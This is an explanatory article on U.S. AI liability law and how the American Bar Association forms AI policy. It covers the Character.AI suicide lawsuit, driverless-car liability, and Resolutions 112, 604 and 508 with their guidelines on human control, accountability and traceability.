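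At We Robot in 2013, someone asked whether a person might one day sue over addiction to a robot's affection and the trauma of losing it. The audience was amused, but Wu thought such cases were likely, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The Institute held a panel on the subject on 14 October 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Mixed Emotions* (2025). Santa Clara Law listed privacy, tort and deceptive practices among the legal issues. In 2026, the American Bar Association told companies using such AI to "watch out for lawsuits, legislation, and regulators".

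Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app, after her teenage son's suicide. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, a federal court in Florida in 2025 treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, as opposed to the ideas or expressions in it. That distinction lets an injured person sue over how a company built a chatbot without asking the court to hold the company liable for words alone.

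Garcia also sued Google, which raised the software supplier's problem from the robot example. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability in the U.S* explains that the court had to consider whether a developer could be liable as a component maker when another company built its language model into a larger system. The court's pretrial ruling allowed the case to proceed, but Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

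A federal court in New York took a narrower view in December 2025. It dismissed claims about addiction to an online platform because New York law required a physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a defence-side analysis first published by Law360. Under that ruling, the heartbroken robot owner of 2013 would probably lose a product liability claim. Neither case appears in the public descriptions of the Institute's panels, so it isn't clear whether the speakers discussed them.

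Since 1 January 2026, defendants in California civil suits can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm, according to Humanoid Liability's *California AI Liability Laws* (2025), an anonymous online guide. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the claim. The rule is consistent with the accountability clause of the ABA's Resolution 604, which also holds people and organisations responsible rather than the AI.

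### Could liability keep useful machines off the market?

The main objection to heavy liability is that it may discourage companies from making machines that would save lives. At a driverless-car conference in 2012, the organisers asked the audience to name the main obstacle to the technology, and the most common answer was "legal issues". Wu, who spoke there, admits that the poll was unscientific and didn't separate liability from regulation, but he takes the fear seriously. In his worst case, lawsuits drive some manufacturers out of robotics and deter others from ever entering it.

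He replies that companies can control much of the risk by preventing accidents and preparing for the lawsuits that remain. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who presented with Wu on driverless cars at the ABA's 2016 annual meeting, expects makers of automated cars to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of crash costs. Because software will do the driving, a larger share of crashes will lead to product claims, but there should be far fewer crashes.

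A made-up example shows both the strength and the limit of this reply. If crashes now cost $100 billion a year and carmakers pay 5%, they pay $5 billion. If automation cuts the total to $30 billion and carmakers pay half, society saves $70 billion, but the carmakers' bill triples to $15 billion. They would have to recover the difference through higher prices or insurance. Smith thought the industry's costs would be large but not extraordinary.

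Another proposal is a safe harbour, which would protect a company from liability once its machines were safe enough. Casey calls a blanket version fatally flawed. One difficulty is that a car can be safer than human drivers on average and still have a defect that its maker could have fixed for $11.

A questioner at We Robot raised the moral issue with Wu, saying that even if automated cars were twice as good as human drivers, their makers would knowingly release a product that would kill some people. Wu replied that manufacturers would emphasise the lives they saved. That is a good argument for allowing the cars on the road, but it may be less persuasive in court, where jurors see the injured person and know of the people saved only through statistics.

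Driverless taxis have since entered regular service in several U.S. cities without general immunity from lawsuits. Liability evidently didn't prevent this, though it may have made their developers slower and more careful.

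## How AI proposals become ABA policy

An AI proposal becomes ABA policy only when the House of Delegates approves it. The House meets twice a year and has nearly 600 delegates from ABA bodies and from state, local and specialty bar associations, according to ABA Journal's *House of Delegates adopts nearly 30 policies on wide-ranging legal issues* (2026). SciTech has only two delegates, so it has to persuade hundreds of lawyers from other fields.

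### From draft to vote

A few members usually start a resolution by drafting a short policy text and a longer report explaining it. The SciTech Section's council would then have to approve a committee's draft before the Section could sponsor it. The sponsor looks for co-sponsors among other ABA bodies, each of which votes separately.

The sponsor also completes a form for the delegates, covering the cost to the association, existing ABA policies, pending legislation, any dissenting views and the sponsor's plans for using the policy. *Resolution 604* (2023), the ABA's broadest AI policy, includes such a form. The Tort Trial and Insurance Practice Section voted to co-sponsor the resolution on 16 November 2022, before the sponsor, the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force, voted on 2 December. SciTech voted last, on 20 December, and the House adopted the resolution on 6 February 2023.

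A sponsor doesn't have to be a section. The American Bar Association's *Daily Journal* (2026) lists proposals that the House considered in February 2026 from state bar associations, commissions and, in one case, two individual ABA members. A member of the AI committee could therefore bring a proposal without the Section's support, though getting it adopted would probably be harder. At the February meeting, the House adopted most resolutions as submitted and a few with changes, and one sponsor withdrew its proposal.

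The House also tightened its own rules that day, requiring sponsors to check the citations in their resolutions and reports. The House gave no reason in the official record, but by then courts had caught many lawyers citing fake cases generated by AI tools.

Adopting a proposal doesn't change the law. Best Law Firms' *ABA Takes Aim at Trump Policies on Law Firms and Immigration* called a set of 2025 resolutions on other subjects "largely symbolic" but noted that they allow the ABA's leaders to pursue concrete action, including lawsuits. Lobbyists in the ABA's Governmental Affairs Office can also use an adopted text when they meet lawmakers. Some policies have been central to the ABA's advocacy for many years, according to NCBarBlog's *Report From the ABA Midyear Meeting* (2026).

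### The Section's comments to NIST

A section can comment without waiting for a House vote if it speaks only for itself. In 2019 NIST was planning the federal government's part in developing technical standards for AI, such as agreed ways to test a system's accuracy. The American Bar Association Section of Science & Technology Law (2019) sent the agency twelve pages of comments on 10 June, with a cover letter signed by William Baker, then the Section's chair. The letter and comments both carry a notice that neither the House nor the Board of Governors had approved them.

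The Section wanted industry to lead. It preferred voluntary standards agreed on by companies, government and other interested groups, and it wanted governments to limit mandatory requirements. Companies would mostly certify their own compliance. The Section praised NIST's earlier work but warned it against "front-running", or getting ahead of agreement within industry and other groups outside government. It also wrote that standards should not "limit or impede the pace of AI innovation".

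The same document includes surprisingly demanding technical requests. The Section wanted AI tools to keep a secure audit trail so that a person could later check whether a decision was faulty. Tools should identify the size, makeup and source of their training data, and display their decisions in aggregate so that people could see whether results differed by race, sex, disability and other protected traits. In legal work, a person should always be able to take part in the decision, or at least correct the result before it became final.

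These positions are compatible, since a voluntary standard can be strict. But a company could ignore it, and someone harmed by a faulty decision might then find no audit trail. The Section didn't explain how to prevent that. It did urge the United States to adopt its own standards to remain competitive, because Britain and the European Union had already published AI principles.

Several pages concern lawyers' ethical duties. In 2012 the ABA changed "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance" in the title of a model ethics rule. The Section took this to mean that lawyers must supervise software as well as people, and must understand the software well enough to do so.

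NIST published its plan in August 2019. Nothing shows that the Section's comments changed it. The comments don't name their drafters or mention the AI committee.

### Resolution 112: AI in legal practice

SciTech also took an AI proposal, Resolution 112, to the House that summer, and the delegates adopted it on 12 August 2019. The resolution urges courts and lawyers to address bias, transparency and explainability (whether anyone can give reasons for a system's result), the ethical and beneficial use of AI, and control over AI and its vendors.

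The Section's draft extended beyond legal work. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, the House added the words "in the practice of law". The policy therefore covered a biased program for predicting court rulings but not one for screening tenants.

LawNext found few specifics in the resolution or its report about how courts and lawyers should handle these issues. The Section planned to work with other ABA bodies to study a possible model standard. Nelson and Simek (2020), in *The ABA Tackles Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, welcomed the resolution and expected a working group to define guidelines for lawyers and perhaps bring a model standard to the House.

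The report for Resolution 604 lists only two earlier AI policies, and neither is a model standard, so no such standard seems to have passed by February 2023. More detailed guidance came from the ABA's ethics committee, which issued its first formal opinion on generative AI in July 2024. Courts have treated the ABA's formal opinions as persuasive when interpreting state ethics rules, according to ABA Journal, so an opinion like this may affect a lawyer's daily work more than Resolution 112 does.

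In the other earlier policy, Resolution 700 of February 2022, the House urged governments not to use pretrial risk scores unless the data behind them was transparent, public and validated to show that it was free of bias. This request is much firmer than Resolution 112 because an outsider can check whether a court has followed it.

### Resolution 604: everyone who builds or uses AI

Resolution 604 applies far beyond legal practice. The Cybersecurity Legal Task Force, which coordinates the ABA's work on computer security, sponsored it. Claudia Rast of the law firm Butzel Long and Maureen Kelly of the defence contractor Northrop Grumman co-chaired the task force. SciTech co-sponsored the resolution with the Antitrust Law Section, the Tort Trial and Insurance Practice Section and the Standing Committee on Law and National Security.

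Lucy Thomson, the past SciTech chair who later led the AI Task Force, helped develop the resolution and presented it to the House as a delegate of the District of Columbia Bar. She and Roland Trope, a New York lawyer, were the contacts for questions about it. According to ABA Journal's *ABA House adopts 3 guidelines to improve use of artificial intelligence* (2023), Thomson told the delegates that AI experts from across the association had spent a year on the text. Members of the AI committee may have been among those experts, but neither the resolution nor its report mentions the committee.

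The policy has three guidelines:

1. People should have authority, oversight and control over AI products and systems.
2. People and organisations should be accountable for harm that their actions or their use of AI cause, unless they took reasonable measures to mitigate it.
3. Developers should make their AI transparent and traceable by documenting key decisions, while protecting intellectual property.

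The House also urged Congress, federal agencies, and state legislatures and regulators to follow these guidelines in laws and standards. In the guidelines, "developers" includes businesses that supply, integrate or operate a system, so a hospital that runs a diagnostic program should meet the same guidelines as the company that built it.

The text doesn't define human control, which could mean that a person approves every action or only that a person can switch the system off. That leaves a large gap for agentic AI, which may take hundreds of steps between human decisions.

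### The exception for reasonable measures

The sponsors wanted responsibility for AI to stay with people and legal entities because an injured person can sue a human being or a company, but not a robot or an algorithm, which the law treats as property. If a company could shift responsibility to its software, they argued, the injured person would have nobody to sue.

The exception then removes part of this protection. If the home robot's maker pays for the $300,000 safety fix and the robot injures a visitor anyway, the visitor could still win under strict product liability. Under the wording of Resolution 604, however, the maker could reply that it had taken reasonable measures, which is much closer to a negligence standard.

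The rule differs slightly from negligence, though, because an exception that begins with "unless" looks more like a defence, which the maker, not the injured person, would have to prove. If a legislature wrote the rule that way, the injured person would be better off than under negligence but worse off than under strict liability. The resolution doesn't specify who has the burden of proof or what counts as reasonable.

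The drafters may not have meant to replace strict liability. A footnote in the American Bar Association report assumes that an existing product liability rule, the component-part doctrine, would still apply. Under that rule, the maker of a sound component isn't liable for a defect in the larger system that another company built around it. A firm that supplies a language model to a robot maker would want to rely on this, but it would first have to show that the model wasn't defective, which is hard to settle for a model with thousands of uses. The footnote is also background and isn't part of the policy the House adopted.

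A lobbyist could therefore quote the resolution to support a bill that holds companies responsible for their AI, and a company could quote the same sentence to argue for a defence.

### Transparency and traceability

In the report, transparency means that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, can understand its result and can challenge it where appropriate. For example, someone refused a loan by a bank's software should be told more than that a computer made the decision. The report relies here on principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Those principles don't generally require companies to publish source code or data sets.

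For traceability, developers should record their main decisions when they make them, using automated tools where they can. The left and middle columns below condense the report's list; the examples in the right column are invented.

| Subject | What to record | Example for a home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Expected uses, and how people control inputs and outputs | It may carry dishes but not children |
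| Data | Types, amounts and sources of training data | Video from 200 test kitchens |
| Risk | Hazards and unintended bias | It could topple on a staircase |
| Cybersecurity | Threats to the software, data and model | An intruder could send a false update |
| Design | Main trade-offs, and the risks they reduce | A slower arm that hits less hard |
| Testing | Malfunctions, unexpected results and corrections | Four falls in 1,000 trials, and the repair |

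After an accident, engineers could use these records for root cause analysis, which traces a failure back to its cause. An injured person's lawyer could use them too, because they might show whether the maker's update or the owner's training changed the robot's behaviour, which can decide a product liability case. The records would also give a careful maker the documents that Stephen Wu thinks jurors want to see.

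Companies can ignore the resolution, so the sponsors overstated its effect when they claimed it would "ensure" that courts could resolve disputes over AI. The wording on intellectual property is also weak. Under the guideline, developers should keep records, but it doesn't specify who may see them, so a company could follow it and still refuse to show its files until a judge ordered it to.

### How the House and outside groups received it

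Published accounts of the debate mention only supporters, and the sponsor's form lists no minority views. Laurel Bellows, a past ABA president, told delegates that keeping up with AI was part of their responsibility as lawyers. Al Harvey of the Senior Lawyers Division talked about ChatGPT, which was then about ten weeks old and already causing problems for law professors. Harvey wanted the ABA to have "a seat at the table" when policymakers wrote AI rules, according to the Federalist Society (2023).

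The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, described the resolution without praising or attacking it. It noted that the ABA's earlier AI resolutions had concerned the legal profession, while this one was aimed at technology organisations. In *American Bar Association Adopts New AI Accountability Resolution* (2023), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI, called the appeal to lawmakers the most significant part of the resolution. It repeated the exception for reasonable measures without objecting, which is a little surprising for a group that files complaints against companies over AI.

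### Narrower policies since 2023

The House adopted two AI policies in 2025. One called for a federal law against using AI to copy a person's voice or likeness without permission, with protection for free speech and privacy. The House probably adopted it in February, since the ABA was backing a bill on the subject by April and the House didn't meet again until August.

The August policy, Resolution 505, urged law schools to adopt "clear, specific and transparent" policies on students' use of generative AI, according to ABA Journal's *ABA House adopts policy on law firm intimidation, immigration issues* (2025). Penton (2025), in *ABA Policymakers Vote To Oppose Targeting Of Law Firms*, said the vote clarified the ABA's position on the proper use of AI by law students. The resolution left the rules to the schools, so one school could ban AI in essays while another required it. The news coverage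 of the two policies doesn't name their sponsors.

On 9 February 2026 the House adopted Resolution 508 on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. It urges federal, state, local, tribal and territorial officials to prevent and reduce the dangers of generative AI and deepfakes in technology-based abuse involving students. A typical case might be a pupil who uses an app to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. The American Bar Association record lists nine sponsors, and SciTech isn't among them. The Section of Civil Rights and Social Justice is listed first, and the others include the commissions on domestic and sexual violence and on women in the profession.

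SciTech proposed Resolution 112, co-sponsored Resolution 604 with three other bodies, and had no recorded part in Resolution 508. By 2026 AI had become part of other sections' subjects, and the abuse of students is an obvious matter for civil rights lawyers, so SciTech's smaller role does not necessarily mean that it had lost interest.

Accounts of the next meeting, on 3-4 August 2026, don't mention an AI resolution. Sullivan Papain's *Chris DelliCarpini Attends ABA Annual Conference and House of Delegates Meeting*, a law firm's news item, describes votes on recruitment, students' mental health and devices that make guns fire faster. Two Law360 articles cover other topics: *ABA To Assess Aggressive BigLaw Campus Recruitment* includes changes to the client confidentiality rules, and *ABA Seeks Bar Exam Reform Following Tech Failures* covers the bar exam. The House considered dozens of resolutions,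 so these accounts could have missed one on AI. The House meets again during the ABA's conference of 27 January to 1 February 2027. That will be its first chance to consider a resolution on superintelligent AI since the October Institute made that its theme.

### What lawmakers have done with the texts

The sponsors of Resolution 604 planned to send it to members of Congress, state legislators and company executives, and encouraged the ABA to cite it in amicus briefs, the arguments that outsiders submit in court cases. No clear evidence has been found that any law, agency rule or court decision draws on the resolution, or that California took its rule against blaming the AI from the ABA.

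The ABA has had more visible contact with Congress through teaching. In 2024 the AI Task Force and the lobbying office helped run a "crash course" for members of Congress and their staff on generative AI, data privacy and security. A webinar on deepfakes followed in 2025. The ABA's lobbyists say the association also learns from these meetings which AI issues worry federal policymakers, and uses this knowledge when it develops new policy.

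The clearest use of an ABA position involves the No Fakes Act of 2025, a bill on AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. It would make people and companies liable for distributing a copy that they knew the person copied had not authorised. This test is narrower than negligence, because a distributor that carelessly failed to check might not be liable. The bill would also override future state laws on such copies.

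In April 2025 the office of Senator Chris Coons, one of the bill's sponsors, acknowledged the ABA's support in a press release. The release shows that a senator found the endorsement useful, but not that the ABA shaped the bill. A Senate subcommittee held a related hearing the following month. The ABA Journal published the lobbyists' account in 2026, which reported no progress on the bill beyond its referral to both chambers' judiciary committees.
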